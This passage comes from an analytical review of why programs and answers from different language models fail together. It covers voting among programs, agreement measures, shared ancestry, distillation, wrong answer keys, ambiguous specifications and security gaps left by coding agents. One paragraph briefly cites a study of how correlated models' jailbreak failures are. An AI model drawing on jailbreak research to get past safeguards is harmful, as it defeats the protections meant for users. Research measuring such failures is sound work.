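On edge-case tests, the average Z rose from 2.04 to 3.39, and the share of pairs with significant overlap rose from 66% to 72%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned under difficult conditions. That would make a second model less useful for edge cases, where testers most need an independent check.

But there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Z equals φ × √(T − 1), so its maximum rises with the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests score 3 on ten tests and about 4.5 on 21. Converting Z back to φ removes this effect.

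The answer then depends on the three basic tests used for filtering. Nogueira and colleagues "set apart" these tests and also call them held-out, which suggests that they do not count towards T. If they came out of the ten ordinary tests, only seven remain. If they were additional tests, or if the calculation includes them, T is ten:

| Tests | Average Z | T | Approximate φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T includes ten tests | 2.04 | 10 | 0.68 |
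| Ordinary, three of the ten set apart | 2.04 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Edge cases | 3.39 | 20.6 | 0.77 |

Whether correlation rises or falls on edge cases therefore depends on which assumption is used. Including the filtering tests would also inflate φ on ordinary tests, because every remaining program had passed them. The conversion from Z to φ is approximate under either assumption, because the number of edge-case tests varied between problems and an average Z does not convert exactly into an average φ.

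The rise in significant pairs has a similar explanation. If two programs each fail one test out of seven, they have a 14% chance of failing the same one, so a match is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 21 tests the chance is 4.8%, and the same match becomes significant.

The study shows a high φ, roughly 0.7 to 0.8, on both ordinary tests and edge cases, but it does not establish that shared failures are worse on edge cases. Choosing a different model may reduce shared failures slightly more on edge cases. The difference in Z between same-model and different-model pairs was 0.36 on ordinary tests (a difference in φ of 0.12 to 0.15) and 0.78 on edge cases (about 0.18).

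Models that reason differently can still have a high φ if some inputs are hard for all of them, because neither team's baseline accounts for unequal difficulty. The contest study reduces this problem by scoring edge cases separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group of tests. The cause matters little to someone using a second program as a check, because that program misses the error either way.

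### Why the two teams disagree about voting

Ron and colleagues compare a trio with the average single program. Nogueira and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain a trio achieves and whether it beats the best model. Each team's measures can also be applied to the other's results.

If the interceptor programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed on average on less than one of the million inputs. Reducing failures from 387 to 131 therefore gives a redundancy effectiveness of about 0.66, compared with 0.43 for the contest problems. Without the one very bad program, the interceptor figure would be about 0.29. On the contest problems, voting among three raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which is a reduction in failures of only about a sixth by the measure that Ron and colleagues use.

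Both teams' results also show that voting does not always beat a good single program. The most reliable pair of models in the contest study, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 with voting, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Programs from a weaker model sometimes outvoted a correct answer. In the interceptor experiment, 27 programs never failed, so no vote could have improved on them.

A buyer who already knows which model is best should therefore use it before paying for a panel. But finding the best model requires good tests. All 48 interceptor programs had passed the same kind of entry test, including the one that failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting among three programs would have protected the buyer from that program, but not from the mistake about circles.

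The contest study left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost, so its reliability figures may be too low for the best current systems. The interceptor experiment included large models from several companies and still found 18 programs that failed together. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short and precisely specified, and that failures in real projects are likely to be less independent. That seems plausible for ambiguous requirements, but neither team tested it. *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026), a talk by a co-author of the contest study, lists realistic problems as future work.

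### Comparing models with people on the same tasks

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared about 40,500 programs from 14 models with 19,070 that people had submitted to an online contest site before such models existed. The study used only three tasks but ran all the programs for a task on the same tests. It counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, which is more generous than a majority vote because it assumes that something can pick out the correct output when the two differ.

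On one task, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, the models failed together where people mostly succeeded. Among programs that passed at least one test, 74% of the human ones were perfect, compared with 12% of those from commercial models. More than 90% of the programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro were only partly correct. Pairing two model-written programs reduced failures by a factor of only about 1.15. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not follow the exact output format. If so, many of the 5,180 partly correct programs may have done the arithmetic correctly and failed together only because of how they printed the result.

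The opposite happened on a task that gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest of certain sequences that start between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, which suggests that many people assumed the smaller number would come first. Smaller open models struggled much as people did. The commercial models may have done better because the problem is well known, and Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen it in training.

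They also report large gains from pairing highly reliable programs. They discarded the least reliable programs until the rest failed on one test in 10,000 on average. If those programs failed independently, pairs would fail 10,000 times less often than single programs. On the sequence task, the actual factor was 168 for pairs of human-written programs and 3,345 for pairs of model-written programs.

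Such factors are weak evidence of whether flawed programs fail in different ways. Suppose one program in a thousand has a fault, and all the flawed programs have the same one. A random pair would still fail together a thousand times less often than a single program fails, only because the two programs are rarely both flawed.

Almeida and colleagues also found that, at an average failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing a C++ program with a Java program on the sequence task reduced failures by a factor of more than 44,000, compared with about 4,800 for pairs drawn without regard to language. The C++ and Java reduction is more than twice what would be expected if the programs failed independently. But few flawed programs remain at that failure rate, and the researchers warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the gain. In the other two studies, changing the language had a much smaller effect.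 Using different languages may help with errors that depend on the language, but the mistake about circles appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also made the models' programs more diverse on two of the three tasks. But the number of usable programs for one of these tasks fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest. A higher temperature made almost no difference on the factorial task, where the same error was common across the models.

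Pairs of one human and one model-written program did even better on the sequence task, reducing failures by a factor of 6,342 at the one-in-10,000 level. People and models had trouble with different tests, so one program could work where the other failed. But the human programs were all written without AI, and Campos asks in his talk how many such programs people still write.

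## What makes the mistakes of different models alike?

Two models may make the same mistake because they learned from the same text, because they descend from the same earlier model, or because the question would mislead almost anybody. Experiments suggest that common ancestry and training on another model's answers both make errors more alike. Shared training text is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, because developers rarely disclose what they trained a model on and most studies can only observe the finished models.

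The largest of these studies use multiple-choice tests instead of code, because public leaderboards include hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the match rate was 60%, as mentioned in the first section. Random picking would give 33%, and 97.5% of pairs exceeded 33%. Their other result comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, models matched on 42% of the questions that both got wrong. Random picking would give 13%, and every pair exceeded 13%.

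Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the match rate between two models changes with one property while the others stay the same. They analyzed 60,726 pairs of models on Hugging Face and 2,485 on Helm. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and having the same architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also matched more often. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. They could not include architecture there because many of the models are proprietary.

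The effect of accuracy depends on both models in the pair. These are the match rates that the regression predicts for models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures), where "strong" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy and "weak" means one below:

| Pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
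| Both weak | 39% | 52% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar errors as they improve. The Helm figures fit this conclusion well. But on Hugging Face, having the same company and architecture adds 14 points, much more than the difference between a weak pair of models and a strong pair.

The regression shows only associations, and the "architecture" effect may have little to do with architecture. The Hugging Face leaderboard contains many models that individuals made by training a large company's model a little further, so two models with the same architecture often also derive from the same original model. Each model also appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

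### CAPA and the trend with capability

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Unlike error consistency, described in the first section, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement. It also uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

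For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its own probabilities. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement. If every question has n options, and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, the agreement expected by chance is:

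chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average. Chance agreement is then 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. The formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises CAPA just as it raises the match rate.

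Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. The average was higher in more accurate groups. This trend appeared on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test that Helm uses. The Hugging Face results also use MMLU-Pro, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of the trend.

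### Overlapping text and code

A model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it tends to reproduce what is common in its training data. If most public examples of a function leave out the check for an empty list, models trained on those examples will probably leave it out too, even if different companies built them.

Different models plausibly share flaws, but a high correlation between their errors is weak evidence of this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. It found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 and suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architectures as possible causes. But the correlations may not reflect a shared flaw, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome (1 or 0) is the same for every model. If two forecasters both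 correctly give each of a series of coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, their errors are either both +0.5 or both −0.5 on every toss, which is a perfect correlation.

Counts of unanimous errors have a different weakness, because difficult questions can raise them too. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many. But Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty predicts that a set of difficult questions could produce the same count whether or not the models were trained on the same books.

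Training data may affect which mistakes models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compares the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than random picking would explain. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which its developer trained further on code, was unusual among them, and Bradley thinks the code may be why. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model, which differs from the others in more than its training data.

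The 1986 experiment suggests that common errors don't necessarily come from a common training set. The coding agents may have learned the wrong circle formula from public code, but the students had trouble with similar inputs without any such data.

### A common base model

Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of text and then adapt it for particular uses. Two models adapted from the same base start with the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and therefore the same errors. Further training changes only some of those errors. On the Helm benchmark, a Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it came from gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed.

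*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separated the effect of common ancestry from that of a shared training data recipe. Common ancestry raised the correlation between models' failures more than five times as much as a shared recipe did, although failures were already highly correlated in pairs that shared neither.

In Bradley's comparison, most of the Llama models also group together. One exception is the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, whose wrong answers differed markedly from those of every other model, including its base model. If Bradley's data for this model are sound, later training can remove much of the resemblance between models' mistakes.

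For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Models in the same family were not noticeably more alike in their errors than models from different families. However, models in the same family may not share a base model, because developers often train different sizes and generations separately.

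### Training on another model's answers

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice known as distillation. The new model can pick up the older one's mistakes along with its knowledge, even if the two were not built from a common earlier model.

Goel and colleagues measured how often a model trained on another model's labels repeats that model's mistakes, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, each with two possible answers. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. On new questions that the small model got wrong and the comparison copy got right, the larger model trained on the small model's labels answered 72% correctly and repeated the small model's mistake on the other 28%.

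Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random sample of examples also changed about 11% of a model's answers, and the figure may be higher for difficult questions. But the larger model probably learned a substantial share of the errors from its teacher. It repeated 44% of the teacher's mistakes on the examples it had trained on, where the teacher's influence was most direct.

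It is harder to say how much distillation contributes to the similarity between commercial models. Goel and colleagues left pairs of models from the same developer out of their trend partly to exclude the effect of distillation, but a company can also train on a competitor's outputs.

### Preference training

After the first stage of training, developers usually show a model examples of good responses (instruction tuning). Many then train it to produce the kind of answer people prefer (preference training). This can narrow the range of its answers. According to Kim and colleagues, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that code from a model varied less than the code in its training data. The loss of variety was worse in models with preference training, and changing the prompt or the temperature did not remove it.

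A model with a narrow range of outputs repeats itself, but two such models make the same mistake only if they narrow towards the same answer. Suppose 60% of public examples of a function leave out the check for an empty list. If two models independently reproduce this mixture, both will leave out the check 36% of the time. If later training makes each model always write the most common version, both will leave it out every time, even though neither has seen any new code. Preference training could also make the models differ, for example if one company's raters reward careful checks and another's reward short programs.

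Goel and colleagues found that the trend with capability was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They also compared five pairs of models before and after tuning. One of the models, Falcon3 Mamba, uses an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The table gives CAPA on a scale where 0 is chance:

| Pair | Base versions | Tuned versions |
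|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In every pair, the tuned versions of the models were more alike than the base versions, and for pairs from different companies the similarity was four to seven times as high. Goel and colleagues suspect that the companies used similar instruction data. We can't tell from this comparison how much preference training itself contributed, because the tuned versions also differ from the base versions in other ways.

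The table also suggests that a different architecture is not enough to make errors independent. Among the base versions, the two Falcon3 models were the most alike, despite their different architectures. After tuning, however, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to the transformers from other companies than to Falcon3 Mamba. With only one Mamba model, it is hard to conclude more.

### Similar internal representations

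A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, and calculates its answer from them. Kim and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found similarities between different models' representations. In one, researchers translated one model's representations into another's. In the other, layers at similar depths in different models responded similarly. Kim and colleagues suggest that these similarities may explain why different models' errors match.

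Similar representations could be a link between training and shared errors, but something must have made them similar. They also don't predict errors in particular, because two models that represent a problem in the same way should agree on right answers as well as wrong ones.

In the Fermi study, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This is consistent with earlier research, which found that language models represent numbers on a compressed scale. But the pattern explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average error from one question to the next. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the errors of different models still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. People's estimates also drift towards the middle of a range, so the pattern isn't unique to language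 models.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

Some questions have one wrong answer that a model is much more likely to choose than the others. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages that contained the answers, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the three options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It sometimes favored the same answer even when Bradley removed the question and listed only the options. The wording of an option can therefore lead a model to choose it regardless of the question.

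Models may make the same mistake because they correctly answer an easier question than the one asked. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked Claude and Gemini models to estimate how strongly each factor in a dataset affects an outcome. Across three pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Part of this similarity came from confusing a factor's effect on its own with its effect when the other factors stay the same. For example, house prices rise with the number of rooms, but much less so among houses with the same floor area. Removing this confusion from the errors lowered the correlations on real datasets where the factors move together. The correlations remained on a randomized test, so the confusion does not explain all of the similarity.

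Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average CAPA was about the same at every level, apart from a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant factor. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so their check does not show whether strong models still make more similar mistakes than weak ones on equally difficult questions.

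They also measure difficulty using the same answers whose similarity they want to explain. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a study of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, warns that such a measure defines difficulty by the models' own weaknesses, so it uses the error rates of the students who took the exam instead. The same approach would help separate questions that are hard for everybody from those that are hard mainly for language models.

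Controlling for question difficulty can change a result considerably. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote in English and in another language. On one measure of similarity, pairs of correct answers scored 0.293 higher than pairs with the same wrong answer. When the researchers matched questions on difficulty, the gap fell to 0.073, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers note that the matching may also remove part of a real difference.

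### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key marks a wrong option as correct, two models that give the right answer will be scored as making the same mistake. This happens more often with good models, and because they make fewer real errors, these false matches make up a larger share of their measured errors.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test, and the models' real errors are independent and random. Two models that are right 60% of the time would give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that are right 90% of the time, the figure would be 73%. The more accurate models would appear to make more similar mistakes, but only because of the errors in the key.

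Kim and colleagues use the answer keys without checking them for errors. Goel and colleagues checked their trend for the effects of difficulty, tuning and architecture, but not of errors in the key. Bradley's study gives a reason to check for such errors. All 37 models he tested missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same option, and on six others, 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

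Bradley considers such cases exceptional and believes that most of the keys are right. Across all 160 questions, the models often chose different wrong answers. The share that picked the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from 23%, roughly what random picking would give, to 100%. But the seven questions with near-total agreement are also the most likely to have a wrong key, so they are weak evidence about the other 153.

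Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain much of the Hugging Face result. Suppose two models with independent errors each get half of a ten-option test right, about what Llama 3.1 70B scored on MMLU-Pro. If the keys to all 160 questions were wrong, the expected match rate would rise only from 11% to 12%. If 5% of the keys were wrong, the rate would still be only 14%, far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found. Wrong keys could matter more on Helm, because its test is easier and strong models make fewer real errors there. They may explain part of the steep rise with accuracy in the Helm regression.

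Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the Fermi questions as possible errors. Removing these questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. They conclude that errors in the key are not the main source of the similarity between the models' mistakes, but they can't say whether the rest comes from shared knowledge or from the questions themselves.

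Human ratings can cause the same problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. Each model's differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with those of another model, for typical pairs from different companies. But if a human rater is unusually generous to one résumé, every model will seem too strict about it. If the human ratings contain as much random error as each model's, the errors in the human ratings alone produce a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

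### Why code seems to show the opposite trend

On multiple-choice tests, stronger models make more similar mistakes. But in the contest study, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in ways less similar to those of other models, though still more similar than chance would explain.

Kim and colleagues measure whether two wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues measure whether two programs fail the same tests, whatever their outputs. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues found the same upward trend using error consistency, which also ignores whether wrong answers match.

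The choice of pairs probably matters more. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. In the contest study, most of the models available to pair with a strong one were weaker. Like φ, the score Z stays low when two programs fail very different numbers of tests, even if the weaker program fails every test that the stronger one fails.

If stronger models' programs fail fewer tests, this alone would lower their scores with weaker models. It would also fit the contest study's finding that programs from the same strong model still had high scores with each other.

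Errors in answer keys may also contribute, since they make strong models look more alike on multiple-choice tests. Nogueira and colleagues took the expected outputs from human-written reference programs and dropped problems with more than one valid output, so their study is less prone to this problem. To find out whether the two trends conflict, researchers would need to compare pairs of strong models on the same programming tasks and report what share of each program's failures also occur in the other program.

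## Why do models leave the same gap when a requirement is silent or ambiguous?

A program has to do something specific on every input, even where its specification is silent or ambiguous. A person who notices the gap can ask the customer, but a model usually picks an answer and writes the code. Recent experiments show that the same model often picks the same answer every time. It is less clear whether different models interpret ambiguous wording the same way, but when security companies gave several coding agents the same brief, all the agents left out some of the same protections.

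### From an incomplete sentence to finished code

One task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description does not define "maximum" for such a list. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times, and each time its program returned the largest number, whole or decimal. The exercise's tests accept only the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "abc", Claude's program returns 7.5, but the tests require 3.

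A model writes code one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. When the function has to skip the text items, the model could write a check for whole numbers or a check for any number. It will probably give the higher probability to the reading that is more common in its training data. Once it has written the check for any number, the rest follows from that check, so a comment may say that the function returns the largest number, and a later test may expect 7.5. Nothing in the file shows that there was a choice. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) call this error propagation, because the model's own faulty code becomes part of the text from which it writes the tests.

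A second model that strongly prefers the same reading will usually choose it too, even if neither has learned anything from the other.

### An unclear phrase and a missing need

Some requirements have two readings. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that should "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5.

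Other requirements omit something the customer needs. A shop's specification may allow customers to order any product in stock without specifying who can view an order or how to handle an order for minus three shirts. It may also omit concurrent use, such as two customers buying the last shirt at the same time. If the program checks the stock for both purchases before subtracting either one, the shop sells the same shirt twice.

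*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) classifies every incomplete problem as ambiguous too, which is formally correct because the text allows more than one program. But an omission is harder to find than ambiguous wording. A reviewer may notice that "duplicate occurrences" is unclear, and two programs that interpret it differently give different results on an ordinary list. The shop's specification contains no unclear word. A reviewer who compares the code with it line by line will find nothing missing, and tests that make one purchase at a time will pass.

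### What happens when researchers remove details

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, gave ten models altered versions of 164 short tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each alteration removed one constraint, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors. On HumanEval, for every 100 programs that went from passing to failing, 40 went from failing to passing. On LiveCodeBench, 99 did, so the changes almost canceled out. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to contest problems repeating much of the same information in their text, constraints and examples, which often lets a model recover a deleted detail.

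Removing a detail from a problem description sometimes helped a model solve the problem. One problem asks for the shortest trip through a network of cities and says that no road is longer than a billion units. A model used a wrong formula when the description included that line and the right one when it was removed. Akli and colleagues believe the line triggered a memorized solution. They found 69 contest problems on which altered descriptions consistently improved several models' results. However, the limit on road length does not affect the correct answer, so deleting it tests the model's sensitivity to wording and leaves no real gap in the requirements for the model to fill.

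Richter and Papadakis used versions of MBPP that change what the description allows. The table shows the percentage of the 378 tasks that two models solved on the first attempt:

| Description | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7 | 75.8 |
| Ambiguous | 44.0 | 36.4 |
| Incomplete | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| Contradictory | 12.9 | 11.2 |

The published success rates for a third tested model, Qwen3 32B, almost exactly match those of GPT-4.1 mini on the incomplete and contradictory tasks for every number of attempts. This may be a copying error.

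These figures measure how often a model's guess matches what the writer wanted. The tests accept only the original meaning, so a sensible program that follows another reading fails, and no program can fully satisfy a contradictory description. The losses therefore do not mean that the models became worse at programming.

Repeated attempts helped only a little. After 25 attempts per task, Claude had found the intended behavior on 52% of the ambiguous tasks. Richter and Papadakis also checked whether a model's programs differed from each other. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, ten programs from GPT-4.1 mini gave the same outputs on every test input, and all ten were wrong. This happened on 32% of the incomplete tasks and 50% of the contradictory ones, compared with 11% for the original descriptions. A user who runs the model ten times and looks for disagreement would get no warning in these cases.

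Ten matching programs do not prove that the model never chooses another reading. If it chose another reading in a quarter of attempts, ten attempts would all agree about 6% of the time. According to Richter and Papadakis, ruling out a reading that appears in 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 attempts per task. For Claude, that would cost more than $391 for the MBPP tasks alone.

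The evidence is mixed on whether omissions do more damage than unclear wording. Yang and colleagues rewrote HumanEval tasks in four ways and tested six models. Leaving out details lowered first-attempt success by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a word with two meanings and 4.2 for a phrase with two meanings. But on tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, phrases with two meanings generally did more harm than missing details. GPT-4 lost about 29 points there with every kind of ambiguity, while the other models mostly lost less than ten. Such a uniform loss suggests that something other than ambiguity may have affected GPT-4's results.

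### How often do models ask?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted between one and three necessary details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. They instructed each model to ask a question if the requirement was ambiguous and otherwise to write the code. If a question matched a deleted detail, the model received the answer and could ask again. Filling all the gaps took an average of 1.65 questions per problem:

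| Model | Questions asked per problem | Solved with full description | Solved with details deleted and questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |

Claude asked fewer than one question for every three problems, even though its instructions told it to ask. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the rate slightly, to 0.24 questions per problem. Gemini asked more questions than necessary, but many were about the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment, cited in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote code without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. Newer models may ask more often. A coding agent's harness could also encourage questions,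 but Fang and colleagues did not test this.

Human programmers in the older experiments asked many questions. Bishop reports an average of 150 per team in the NASA experiment and 11 per team in a later one. These numbers are not comparable with those in the table because the teams wrote much larger programs. Still, their questions gave the coordinators a chance to correct the specification.

In Fang and colleagues' study, the best model, Gemini, found the gap in 27% of problems that had one, and asked about both gaps in 8% of problems that had two. If it found each of two gaps independently at the 27% rate, it would find both 7% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that models find it much harder to deal with several gaps at once, but the 8% is what one would expect from a model that misses most single gaps.

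Some of the lost correctness comes from models breaking requirements that are still stated. One problem asks for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given string. Fang and colleagues deleted an example showing that ABC should become ABCBA, and a model then wrote a program that produces ABCCBA, which is one letter longer, even though the description still asked for the shortest palindrome.

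Asking a model whether a description is ambiguous does not solve the problem. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval tasks that contained a word with two meanings, but only about half of its warnings were correct. It must therefore also have flagged about 94% of the original tasks, so a programmer would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

### Do different models choose the same reading?

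Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Richter and Papadakis compared each model's programs only with its own. Yang and colleagues came closer by comparing programs from five models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They counted how often two programs differed in which tests they passed. Averaged over the five models, pairs from the same model differed in 13% of cases on the original HumanEval tasks and 26% on the ambiguous ones. When they pooled the programs from all five models, the figures were 31% and 36%.

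Almost two-thirds of the pooled pairs still had the same test results on ambiguous tasks. But two programs also match if both are correct, or if they fail the same tests with different wrong outputs, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two models chose the same wrong reading.

The results for contradictory tasks have a similar limit. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the intended behavior on 20% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 mini on 18%. Even if the two models succeeded on entirely different tasks, both missed the intended behavior on at least 62%, though they may have missed it in different ways.

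Researchers could test this directly by listing the possible readings of each requirement, finding an input that gives different results under each reading, and sorting the programs by the reading they follow. They would also need a baseline for chance agreement, because two models that choose at random between two readings agree half the time. Giving the same requirements to human programmers would help distinguish a reading that most people find natural from one that mainly models choose.

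The evidence is clearer that models differ in which gaps they notice. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes asked about missing rules about the order of operations or whether they happen all at once. The other three models in that comparison never did. Ambiguous grammar also affected models differently. When Yang and colleagues introduced it into HumanEval tasks, Claude 3.5's score fell 31 percentage points, while every other model's fell less than four.

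### Several agents, one brief

Comparisons of whole applications give more direct evidence that agents leave the same gaps when the requirements omit something. Researchers at Tenzai, a security company, wrote briefs for three web applications, specifying the features but giving no security guidelines. Five coding agents each built all three. According to the researchers' abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference, the 15 applications contained 70 vulnerabilities. Tenzai has a commercial interest in this result because it has its own product for finding vulnerabilities, which it used in the test. It also used other companies' tools, and people verified every finding.

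None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which would let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The agents consistently used a standard method that prevents it. But the applications all lacked protections that needed a separate feature. They did not limit repeated login attempts, send the security headers that tell a browser what a page may do, or protect against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request.

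SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* names the agents as Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin, and reports some faults that not all of them shared. The last column of this table is calculated from the counts:

| Missing protection | Agents that left it out | If one agent left it out, how many of the other four did too? |
|---|---|---|
| Login limits, security headers, request-forgery protection | 5 of 5 | 4 |
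| A check on which addresses the server may contact for a user | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| Refusal of negative orders | 4 of 5 | 3 |
| Refusal of negative prices | 3 of 5 | 2 |

If agents miss the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it, adding a second agent from this group as a reviewer would not help with the problems in the first two rows, though it might help with negative prices. But an agent may notice a problem in another agent's code that it would have left in its own, so these counts don't show how well the agents would check each other.

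The table also leaves out faults unrelated to silent requirements. Tenzai's researchers found that agents often got complex access rules wrong despite "clear and detailed guidance". Given a more complete brief, an agent may add a feature it would otherwise have omitted but implement it incorrectly.

DryRun Security, which sells code-analysis tools, found similar omissions when it tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini with 2.5 Pro (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*). The agents built an allergy tracker and a multiplayer game without security guidance. According to Daniel Vaughan's blog post on the results, *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026), 26 of their 30 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) contained at least one vulnerability. All three agents made access-control errors in both applications.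 Sometimes an agent wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the application. A reviewer who only searched for that code would find it and might assume that the protection worked.

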